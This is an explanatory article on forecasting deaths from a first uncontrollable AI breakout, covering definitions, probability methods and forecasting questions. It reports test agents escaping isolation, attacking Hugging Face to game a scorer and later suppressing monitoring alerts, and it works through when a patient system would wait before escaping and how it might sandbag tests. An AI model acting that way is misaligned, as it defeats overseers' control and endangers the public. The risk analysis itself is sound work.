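# Forecasting the death toll of a first uncontrollable AI system, and the one-million-death threshold

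## What is being forecast, and how a death toll is estimated

Forecasters estimate how many people would die if an AI system escaped human control and nobody had a clear way to bring it back, and how likely the toll would be to reach at least one million. These estimates are conditional, meaning that they take the escape as given and cover only what comes after it. Insurers, epidemiologists and defence planners make similar estimates for other rare disasters. The AI case is harder because no AI system has yet escaped for good, so there are no past tolls to work from.

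People who argue about the danger of AI often confuse three quantities. The first is the chance that such an escape, or breakout, happens, written P(B). The second is the chance that at least one million people die if it does, written P(D ≥ 1,000,000 | B), where D is the number of deaths and the bar means "given that". The third is the expected number of deaths if a breakout happens, written E[D | B], which is the average toll over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

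The chance of a breakout and the chance that a breakout would kill a million people can vary independently. Someone may think a breakout very unlikely and still expect it to kill millions. Confusing the two probabilities also produces large errors. If the chance of a breakout is 5%, and the chance of a million deaths given a breakout is 10%, then the chance that a breakout happens and kills a million people is 0.5%. Quoting the 10% as the overall risk overstates it by a factor of twenty.

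*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to estimate catastrophic harm from AI, takes the same separation from insurance mathematics. Its starting model gives the total loss up to time t as X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + ... + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one disaster. How often disasters happen and how bad each one is are separate problems, with separate evidence. The paper illustrates the second problem with a scenario from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asks insurers what they would lose if a car bomb scattered 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 in central Atlanta. The scenario specifies details such as the street corner and the wind speed. No such bomb has ever gone off, but the insurers only have to estimate the loss if one did, not how likely that is.

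Forecasting the death toll of the first breakout means estimating a single draw of Z. An insurer with thousands of policies can rely on the average because good and bad years even out. With only one draw, the spread of possible tolls matters at least as much as the average.

### What counts as losing control

Loss of control, in the broad sense, means that an AI system operates outside human direction in ways its developers and users did not intend. An uncontrollable breakout is the narrower case in which people also have no clear way to regain control. Some published definitions use the broad sense, some use the narrower one, and some mix the two.

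The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies its AI Act, describes loss of control broadly, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if recovery may still be possible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, note that a literal reading would include events that have already happened, such as a coding assistant wiping a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. They doubt the drafters intended this, because the Code treats loss of control as a risk with a significant impact on the whole EU market. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also sets a fairly low bar, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. *Reframing AI Loss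 of Control* (2026) is broader still. It treats control as a matter of degree, so people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence, and have long been able to.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a narrow definition, which requires "no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a large expert assessment, used nearly the same words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) loosened the definition to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". This includes cases where people regain control after severe losses.

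*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats "extremely costly" and "impossible" as separate categories, because governments can plan a response if regaining control would be extremely costly, but can only work on prevention if it would be impossible. Gruetzemacher adds that "impossible" need not mean extinction, or even catastrophe. People might survive indefinitely in a world where they matter little, so even a permanent loss of control does not determine the death toll.

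The definition matters to a forecaster because it sets the denominator. Suppose there are a thousand losses of control in the broad sense, ten of which nobody can reverse. Five of those ten each kill a million people, and the 990 reversible ones kill nobody. The chance of a million deaths, given a loss of control, is then 0.5% under the broad definition and 50% under the narrow one. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events could therefore give probabilities that differ a hundredfold. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, meets only the broad definition.

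Definitions also differ on whether they include gradual loss of control. In an active loss of control, AI systems work to undermine the measures that constrain them. In a passive loss, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. The Singapore document covers both, while the 2026 safety report's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. "Breakout" fits the active kind much better, since passive loss may have no moment when anything breaks out.

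### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the subject, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic cost of the outcome. From these they defined three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the leading example.

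The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, a figure taken from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. None of the 12 scenarios fell below it; four were classed as strict loss of control and eight as bounded.

| Scenario | Apollo's estimate | What the estimate measures | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Average of the world's total wealth and an older valuation of all human lives | Strict |
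| A highly lethal engineered virus | $120 trillion | 2 to 2.8 billion deaths at $50,000 each | Bounded |
| Shutting down an automated economy | $16.7 trillion | A 15% fall in world output, as in the Great Depression | Bounded |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | $14.4 trillion | The economic cost of COVID-19 | Bounded |
| A security system locks staff out of hospitals, ports and banks | $13.3 trillion | Damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole United States | Bounded |
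| Military AI systems set off skirmishes in Asia | $5.5 trillion | Lost output from a conflict over Taiwan | Bounded |
| Grid-management systems impose blackouts | $2.26 trillion | Three months of undelivered electricity in the EU and the United States | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | Extra medical costs for US adults | Bounded |
| An AI system steals money to bribe people | $3 billion | The money stolen | Bounded |

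The middle class covers a wide range of death tolls, since it includes both an email assistant that makes people nervous and a virus that kills a quarter or more of humanity. Only one of the eight bounded estimates starts from a number of deaths. At the $50,000 per life that Stix and colleagues borrow for the virus, a million deaths would come to $50 billion, and six of the eight scenarios cost more than that. But the blackouts exceed $50 billion in undelivered electricity alone, and their estimated cost would be the same however many people died.

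The chart on which the scenarios appear has another problem. Its axes are severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for both, so the two axes carry one piece of information. They say that money may not be the perfect proxy, and suggest measures of health or wellbeing as alternatives. An irreversible breakout that killed three million people would also be hard to place in the scheme, because it would be permanent but far from maximally severe. The degrees are useful for distinguishing a wiped database from a global disaster, but they don't sort disasters by how many people die.

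### Which deaths to count

A forecaster must first decide which deaths to count. Some deaths are direct, as when a released virus infects and kills someone. Others are indirect, as when a kidney patient dies because the dialysis clinic has no power, or people starve after trade collapses. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly distinguishes first-order effects, such as mass unemployment, from the second-order effects that arise from them, such as the political breakdown that might follow. Chin observes that writers on AI risk often neglect second-order effects. This omission is serious for a death toll because nearly all the deaths in a blackout or an economic collapse may be indirect.

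The usual way to count both direct and indirect deaths is to estimate excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected for the same population and period without the event. If a region normally has 10,000 deaths a month and records 13,000 in each of the two months after a disaster, the excess is 6,000. This method doesn't require tracing each death to its cause, but the expected number, or baseline, is itself an estimate, and the result depends on it. Around 60 million people die in the world each year, so a million extra deaths over five years would raise the annual figure by about a third of one percent. A toll of that size would be unmistakable if the deaths were concentrated, but if they were scattered it might be impossible to distinguish from error in the baseline.

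The death toll also depends on the time window. A biological weapon might kill most of its victims within months, whereas deaths from a ruined economy can continue for a decade, so a one-year window would capture a larger share of the deaths from some causes than from others. The start of the window can be hard to date because, as Stix and colleagues warn, control can be lost gradually. The end can be unclear too. Gruetzemacher notes that a hostile system which people have contained might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again once people relax the restrictions. If people never regain control, the count would continue indefinitely unless it had a set closing date.

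A forecaster also has to decide which deaths the breakout caused. Under the common "but-for" test, familiar from law, the breakout caused the deaths if they would not have happened without it. Carpenter and colleagues use a version of this test in their scenarios, requiring that some earlier action by a person or a machine lead to the catastrophe and that a different action would have averted it. The same deaths can have many but-for causes. If a terrorist releases a virus with an AI system's help, the terrorist and the system are both causes, and so perhaps is whoever left the laboratory unlocked. The test is also hard to apply when the disaster might have happened anyway. Suppose a breakout raises the chance of a certain war from 10% to 40%. If the war comes, one forecaster might attribute (40 − 10) / 40, or three quarters, of the deaths to the breakout. Another might count all of them,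 reasoning that the question is how many people die after a breakout. Either rule is acceptable if the forecaster states it beforehand.

The hardest choice is whether to count deaths that follow from human decisions. Gruetzemacher's most drastic class of response to a hostile AI system is to shut down critical infrastructure, including power and production, and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher writes that losing power on that scale could affect life-support equipment for billions. If a government cuts the electricity and hospital patients die, the but-for test includes them in the toll, because nobody would have cut the power without the breakout. A narrower rule would count only deaths caused by the system's own actions. Excess deaths include both kinds, which seems the better choice for estimating how many people die, though anyone assigning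 blame would want the two counted separately.

### Adding up the pathways

Few people have useful intuitions about the chance that "an AI breakout" kills a million people. The event is too vague. It is easier to think about pathways, which are causal routes from a breakout to deaths: failed infrastructure, a weapon, economic collapse, war. If W₁, W₂ and so on stand for pathways, each of them the course that a breakout takes, then

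P(D ≥ 1,000,000 | B) = Σᵢ P(Wᵢ | B) × P(D ≥ 1,000,000 | Wᵢ)

The chance that a breakout kills at least a million people is the chance that it takes a given pathway times the chance that it then kills that many, added up over all the pathways.

In an example with invented numbers, a breakout has a 20% chance of leading to infrastructure failure, which in turn has a 5% chance of killing a million people. Infrastructure failure therefore contributes 1% (20% × 5%) to the overall chance of a million deaths. The same calculation gives 3% for a weapon (5% × 60%), 1% for economic collapse (10% × 10%) and 2% for war (5% × 40%). Hardly anyone dies in the remaining 60% of cases, so the total is 7%. Infrastructure failure is four times as likely as a weapon in this example, but it contributes only a third as much to the total.

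The sum is valid only if the pathways do not overlap, a condition that Carpenter and colleagues stress for any grouping of AI disasters. Suppose war and blackouts each have a 10% chance, and when either occurs, there is a 50% chance that the other does too. Adding the two gives 20%, but the chance of at least one is 15%. Treating "war with blackouts" as a separate pathway corrects this. It also captures cases where the two causes together kill more than a million people but neither does alone, such as 600,000 deaths from fighting and 600,000 from failed power and water.

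The numbers needed for an estimate are hard to determine. Carpenter and colleagues list four illustrative kinds of disaster (transport and other critical infrastructure, energy systems, biological agents, military escalation) and warn that each may have its own distribution of losses, with unknown averages and extremes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of detailed threat modelling as one of the main gaps in the evidence. It also notes that experts disagree about severity as well as likelihood, with some finding extinction plausible and others dismissing it.

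No one can list all the pathways. Carpenter and colleagues sort disasters into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has thought of. They borrow the term "Lucretius problem" for the assumption that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. A careful forecaster therefore includes an "other" pathway and gives it some probability, even with very little evidence. Leaving it out sets its probability to zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess.

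### Exceedance probabilities and heavy tails

An exceedance probability is the chance that the death toll is at least a given threshold. One million is one such threshold, and laws and company rules set others. The probabilities for all possible thresholds form an exceedance curve, which starts at 100% for zero deaths and falls as the threshold rises.

Take a breakout with only three possible outcomes: a 90% chance of 100 deaths, a 9% chance of one million and a 1% chance of one billion. The median toll, the figure in the middle of the distribution, is 100. The chance of at least one million deaths is 9% plus 1%, or 10%. The mean is

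0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,090,090

or about 10 million. All three figures are correct summaries of the same forecast, and a newspaper could put any of them in a headline. Yet the mean is not close to anything that could happen: no outcome on the list has ten million deaths.

More than 99% of that mean comes from the 1% chance of a billion deaths. The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for most of the expected deaths. This makes the mean extremely sensitive to the probability that forecasters know least about. Shifting half a percentage point of probability from a billion deaths to the mildest outcome would cut the mean to about 5 million, but would lower the chance of at least a million deaths only from 10% to 9.5%.

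That steadiness is a good reason to ask about a threshold, because people can debate whether a 10% chance of a million deaths is about right without first settling the odds of extinction. But the probability of crossing a threshold only loosely constrains the mean. With a 10% chance of at least one million deaths, the expected toll could be as low as 100,000, if the bad cases kill exactly a million people and the rest kill nobody. It could also be around 800 million, if the bad cases kill everyone. The mean is the whole area under the exceedance curve, and the threshold gives only one point on that curve.

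The infrastructure shutdowns that Gruetzemacher discusses could raise one measure while lowering the other. If governments prevented all three outcomes with an immediate power shutdown that was certain to kill one million people, the chance of at least a million deaths would rise from 10% to 100%, while the expected toll would fall from about 10 million to one million.

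## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: a loss of control with no reported deaths

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own, and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked on the inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Over six days at OpenAI they examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. They delegated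 much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

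Many of the test's tasks were impossible or nearly so. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of a group of 198 tasks, out of 898 in total, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, not to steal answers. Most had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

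The agents' motive had nothing to do with hurting people, which helps explain why nobody was hurt, but this is only limited comfort. The records show that some agents noted the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. The most important question for forecasting a death toll is whether they would have gone along with something that endangered lives, but METR's agreement with OpenAI put that question outside the inquiry.

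The episode ended in stages, only partly because people stopped it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator METR could identify. METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then worked their way into OpenAI's systems until 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the runs. One OpenAI team had seen early signs in late May. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

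Nobody has reported any deaths. OpenAI describes harm to data, credentials and computer systems, and says its products kept working throughout. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his case also concerns danger more than injury. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his argument that the company's practices could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk, which would make it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

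OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. It put its largest planned training run on hold. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This system works only while the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls, as it did in July.

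### What one contained event adds to a forecast

Statisticians have a simple rule for estimating how often something happens when it has hardly ever happened. If n events have occurred in T years, the estimated rate is

rate = (n + ½) / T

The added half comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard Bayesian starting assumption. It keeps the estimate above zero before the first event occurs.

Suppose agents have been capable of this sort of break-in for two years, and Hugging Face was the first serious case. The rule gives a rate of (0 + ½) / 2, or one event every four years, before July, and (1 + ½) / 2, or three every four years, afterwards. The single event triples the estimate, and it would do so whatever number of years we assumed.

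For escapes that nobody can reverse, the count was zero before July and is still zero. The rule gives a rate of one every four years both before and after July, but that figure comes entirely from the added half, so it reflects a lack of data more than it forecasts anything. An upper limit is more informative. If such escapes happened at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years would be e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Two years without one therefore rule out, at the usual 95% level, only rates above about 1.5 a year, which hardly anyone believed in to begin with.

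A forecaster might instead estimate what fraction of escapes are irreversible. Suppose, generously, that all 80 of Bonta's incidents were real escapes, independent of one another, and that people reversed every one. The same reasoning would then put the irreversible fraction below about 3.7%. But at 80 escapes a year, a fraction just under that limit would still produce nearly three irreversible escapes annually.

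The rule also rests on two assumptions that fit AI badly. The first is that the rate is constant, whereas both models and safeguards change within months. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The second assumption is that events are independent. The 700 agents recruited one another, so it makes more sense to count one escape than 700, though that count leaves out the escape's size.

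Forecasters also cannot count escapes that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during tests. In each case the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. One case happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August.

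The rate of such incidents also depends on which records are counted. Anthropic found its first three cases among about 141,000 test records in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. A wider search covered 481 million records of all kinds and found four cases in total, or one in 120 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. All three rates are correct, but the highest is about 25 million times the lowest, so a forecaster who wants a yearly rate must first decide which conditions future agents will work under.

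Because people regained control, the zero deaths at Hugging Face are not a data point for the death toll of an irreversible escape.

### Whether current systems could escape for good

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published five months before the break-in, judged that current systems were not capable of causing a loss of control that would be extremely hard or impossible to reverse. It added that the systems were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without supervision.

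METR had reached a similar view after examining AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents run without their developers' knowledge or permission. According to Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they were "comically bad" at key parts of the process, which kept them from doing meaningful damage.

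The most recent assessment covers Anthropic's models as of July. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but removed nothing.

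The reason for the low rating matters more to a forecaster than the rating itself, because a rating based on limited ability no longer holds once models gain that ability, while one based on good safeguards might. Models may gain that ability soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

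### Would the first breakout be small?

The forecast concerns the *first* uncontrollable breakout, and that word could push the toll in either direction.

If abilities grow gradually and systems try to escape at every opportunity, weak systems will try and fail, as they did in July, and slightly better ones will come closer. The first to succeed will then probably be barely capable of escaping, and perhaps will succeed only because somebody was slow to respond to an alert. A system that can barely stay hidden on stolen computers probably can't also build a weapon or bring down a power grid, and people would have learned from the earlier failures. On this view, the first breakout would be milder than later ones and therefore a poor guide to them.

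One weakness in this argument is that it depends on the system staying as it was when it escaped. If nobody can shut it down, it may have years to acquire money and computers, recruit people, or improve itself. An escape that starts small could still cause many deaths over ten years.

The opposing argument starts from a system that cares about succeeding and understands that a failed attempt would get it shut down or retrained. Such a system has a reason to behave well until it expects to win. Let p be its chance of success if it acts now, q its chance if it acts later, and s the chance that it will still be running, with its aims unchanged, when the later date comes. It does better to wait whenever

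s × q > p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and a 30% chance if it acts in six months. If it has a 60% chance of lasting that long, waiting gives it an 18% overall chance of success, so it waits. If its developers will probably replace it, and its chance of lasting is only 20%, waiting gives it a 6% overall chance, so it acts now. The first irreversible breakout by a patient system would come late, when the system was far more capable than it needed to be just to get out, and there might be no failed attempts beforehand to give warning. It could be the worst breakout of all, though a system could win decisively without killing many people.

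Much therefore depends on s. AI companies replace their models every few months, which gives a system a reason to act soon. But a system loses little by being replaced if it expects its successor to pursue the same goals. METR found that some of the July agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the other agents. These were copies running at the same time and co-operating over days, which is very different from one generation of models continuing the plan of another. Still, the finding shows that an agent's willingness to act need not depend on its own gain.

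In most respects the July agents looked impatient. They filled a shared message board with tens of thousands of posts and attacked an outside company for no benefit. Many considered falsifying the records of their own work, but in the cases METR saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human supervisors. More incidents like this, still clumsy and visible but gradually more competent, would suggest that the first breakout will be small. So would evidence that models act on poor opportunities when better ones are coming, or that their skills improve without sudden jumps.

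Such incidents can't settle the matter, because they involve impatient systems, and a patient one would cause none. Evidence of patience would have to come from models that perform worse on tests of dangerous skills than they can, behave better when they detect a test, or mention biding their time in their private reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. It also warns that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Boone reports a more direct sign from California's complaint: in October OpenAI disclosed that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A patient system would need to conceal its actions from human overseers, but an agent merely trying to finish a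 task undisturbed might do the same.

METR's review is also less reassuring because a model might wait before acting. If METR rated the risk low mainly because models lack the ability, a model that hides its ability would get the same rating.

A forecaster who can't decide between the two views can give each a weight. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the first irreversible breakout comes from a barely capable system, which has a 2% chance of killing a million people, and a 30% chance that it comes from a patient system, which has a 50% chance of doing so. The overall chance of a million deaths is then 1.4% plus 15%, or 16.4%, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the patient system. If the patient system's weight were 10% instead of 30%, the overall chance would be 6.8%.

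## Forecasting questions that ask about one million deaths

The percentages in that calculation are invented. Several groups have collected real forecasts of AI disasters that kill a million people, but nearly all give the chance of such a disaster by some date, whether or not a breakout comes first. The answers also depend on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the forecasted event happened. In April 2025, two questions about AI killing a million people before 2040 stood at 10% and 25%, and differences in their rules explain at least part of the gap.

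### The Forecasting Research Institute's question

In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events in the coming decades that would tell a forecaster the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined this as the world's population falling below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with a strong measured record on short-term questions). Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. Question writers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

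One interviewee worried about powerful AI systems controlling things in the physical world, with lethal results such as a war or a military system that people no longer control, and a weak policy response afterwards. This became the question labelled CX50. It comes true if all of the following happen by 2050:

1. AI systems cause more than a million deaths, in one incident or in a series of related incidents within a single year.
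2. A panel of experts finds that no human with at least nominal control over the systems' relevant decisions intended the deaths.
3. Within two years, a panel of experts finds that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%.

CX50 overlaps with an uncontrollable breakout, but each can happen without the other. A system that killed a million people would count as CX50 even if its operators switched it off the same day, while a permanent escape that killed 50,000 people would not. Sudden extinction would not count either, because the third condition requires living experts.

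Seven superforecasters rated CX50 and gave it a 6% chance of coming true. They put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.26% on average, and their forecasts of extinction would rise 23-fold on average if CX50 came true. The more worried specialists did not rate this question.

The 6% is the chance that the deaths occur and the response fails, so the chance of the deaths alone must be at least as high. Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, have estimated how likely the response is to be insufficient if the deaths occur. In *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people ...* (2024), their estimate was 69% when 22 people had answered and 75% when 23 had. Dividing 6% by these figures gives a chance of 8% to 9% for the deaths alone. This is only a rough guide because it combines the opinions of two different groups.

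The 23-fold rise needs more care. Extinction must be at least as likely as extinction that follows CX50, so for any one forecaster

P(U | c) / P(U) ≤ 1 / P(c)

where U is extinction and c is CX50 coming true. Someone who gives CX50 a 6% chance can therefore expect at most a 17-fold rise. For the average to reach 23, at least one of the seven must have thought CX50 less likely than about 4% and expected an enormous change if it happened. If the other six had each expected extinction risk to double, the seventh would have had to expect a 150-fold rise.

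A follow-up survey in early 2024 suggests a smaller effect. This time McCaslin and colleagues averaged the superforecasters' probabilities before comparing them, which limits the influence of one extreme ratio. The average forecast of extinction risk rose from 0.94% to 6.21%, a little under sevenfold, if CX50 came true and experts also found that extinction-level pathogens would become feasible at low cost.

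### How much a forecaster would learn

McCaslin and colleagues ranked their questions by value of information, which is how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change a forecast on another. An event scores highly if it has a reasonable chance of happening and would also change the forecast a lot. The formula is

VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U | c) ‖ P(U)] + P(¬c) × KL[P(U | ¬c) ‖ P(U)]

where ¬c means that the event does not happen. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

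KL[p ‖ q] = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is zero if the forecast stays the same, and it grows as the new forecast moves away from the old one.

Take a forecaster who puts extinction risk at 1%. An AI disaster with a million deaths has a 5% chance of happening and would raise that risk to 10%. The risk if no such disaster happens follows from the other numbers, because the two cases must average out to 1%:

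(0.01 − 0.05 × 0.10) / 0.95 = 0.0053, or 0.53%

The divergence is 0.144 nats if the disaster happens and 0.0014 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 5% and 95% gives 0.0085 nats. The table compares this with a disaster that kills 100 people, which is far more likely but would raise extinction risk only to 1.1%.

| Disaster | Chance | Extinction risk if it happens | Extinction risk if it doesn't | Value of information | Share of maximum |
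|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million deaths | 5% | 10% | 0.53% | 0.0085 nats | 15% |
| 100 deaths | 80% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.0002 nats | 0.4% |

Although its answer will probably be no, the million-death question is worth about 37 times as much as the question about the smaller disaster. People can't learn much when an event they already expect happens. If the smaller disaster is 80% likely, seeing it happen could raise a 1% risk to 1.25% at most, and over four fifths of that question's small value comes from the chance that the disaster doesn't happen. That 80% is realistic. On Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction ...*, 136 forecasters gave an 80% chance to a malfunction that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance to an event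 with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

The last column of the table divides each value by the maximum possible, which is the value of knowing for certain whether extinction will happen. On this scale CX50 scored 6.34%, the highest of the 23 questions that McCaslin and colleagues compared. The second-highest score, 3.55%, went to a question about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet. The best of the ten questions taken from public forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Few questions do much better than CX50. In a related project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, at least half the participants in each group had a question at least 5–10% as informative as knowing the outcome for certain.

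CX50's first place depends on a single respondent. The team first screened all 75 questions with one-minute forecasts and ranked them by the median of superforecasters' answers, and CX50 was not selected. The team later restored it and used the mean, which lets one extreme answer dominate. McCaslin and colleagues defend this choice because an outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. The score changed little from the one-minute forecasts, which had given 6.82%, also because of one outlier. None of the differences between questions in the set was statistically significant.

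The ranking also can't show that one million is a better cutoff than a lower number. The original 75 questions included some about AI disasters with 100, 200, 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, but none of those reached the full comparison.

Will Aldred, commenting on a summary of the study by the Forecasting Research Institute, raised a different problem. A disaster may show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it may also frighten governments into acting and so lower the risk of extinction. He was puzzled that the study's experts were so confident that a warning would mean higher risk. CX50 mostly avoids this objection because its third condition requires that the response fail. The 23-fold rise therefore doesn't apply to a million deaths followed by an effective response, which could even make extinction less likely than before.

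Value of information measures how much forecasters *expect* to learn, and they may be wrong about that. McCaslin and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that people are accurate at conditional forecasts, or at any forecasts decades ahead. Many of the forecasters they surveyed at first broke the rule above by giving answers that made extinction through a particular event more likely than extinction overall.

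### Seven forecasters and a ten-year window

Forecasters gave a higher estimate for a simpler question covering a shorter period. In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that each of several causes would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. They gave AI 10%, war 23%, natural pandemics 22% and biological weapons 2.2%.

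The group published six individual answers for AI: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. It combined them into a forecast of 9.7% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Their ordinary average is 17%. Because the answers vary so much, the choice of averaging method changes the forecast more than many real events would.

One forecaster explained the reasoning behind a high number. This person gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it did and 20% if it didn't:

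0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The 70% is one of the few published forecasts conditional on very capable AI, though it is not conditional on that AI escaping. It also includes wars fought with AI and deliberate misuse. Samotsvety let its categories overlap, so an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The 10% therefore covers much more than breakouts. CX50's 6% leaves out all intended deaths and every disaster that prompts an effective response.

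### Prices for eight death tolls

Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a series of eight questions that differ only in the number of deaths. Manifold is a prediction market, where users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. A share that pays 1 and trades at 0.25 implies a 25% chance. Together the eight prices give an exceedance curve. In April 2025 they were:

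| Deaths, at least | Market price | Chance of reaching this toll, given the one above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | – |
| 1,000 | 60% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 81% |
| 1 million | 25% | 86% |
| 10 million | 18% | 72% |
| 100 million | 16% | 89% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 44% |

Any disaster that kills a million people also kills 100, so dividing the price for the higher death toll by the price for the lower one gives a conditional probability. If some AI disaster kills at least 100 people before 2040, the chance that one kills at least a million is 25 / 78, or 32%. If one kills at least a million, the chance that one kills at least 100 million is 16 / 25, or 64%. Traders apparently thought an AI disaster bad enough to kill a million people would probably kill far more.

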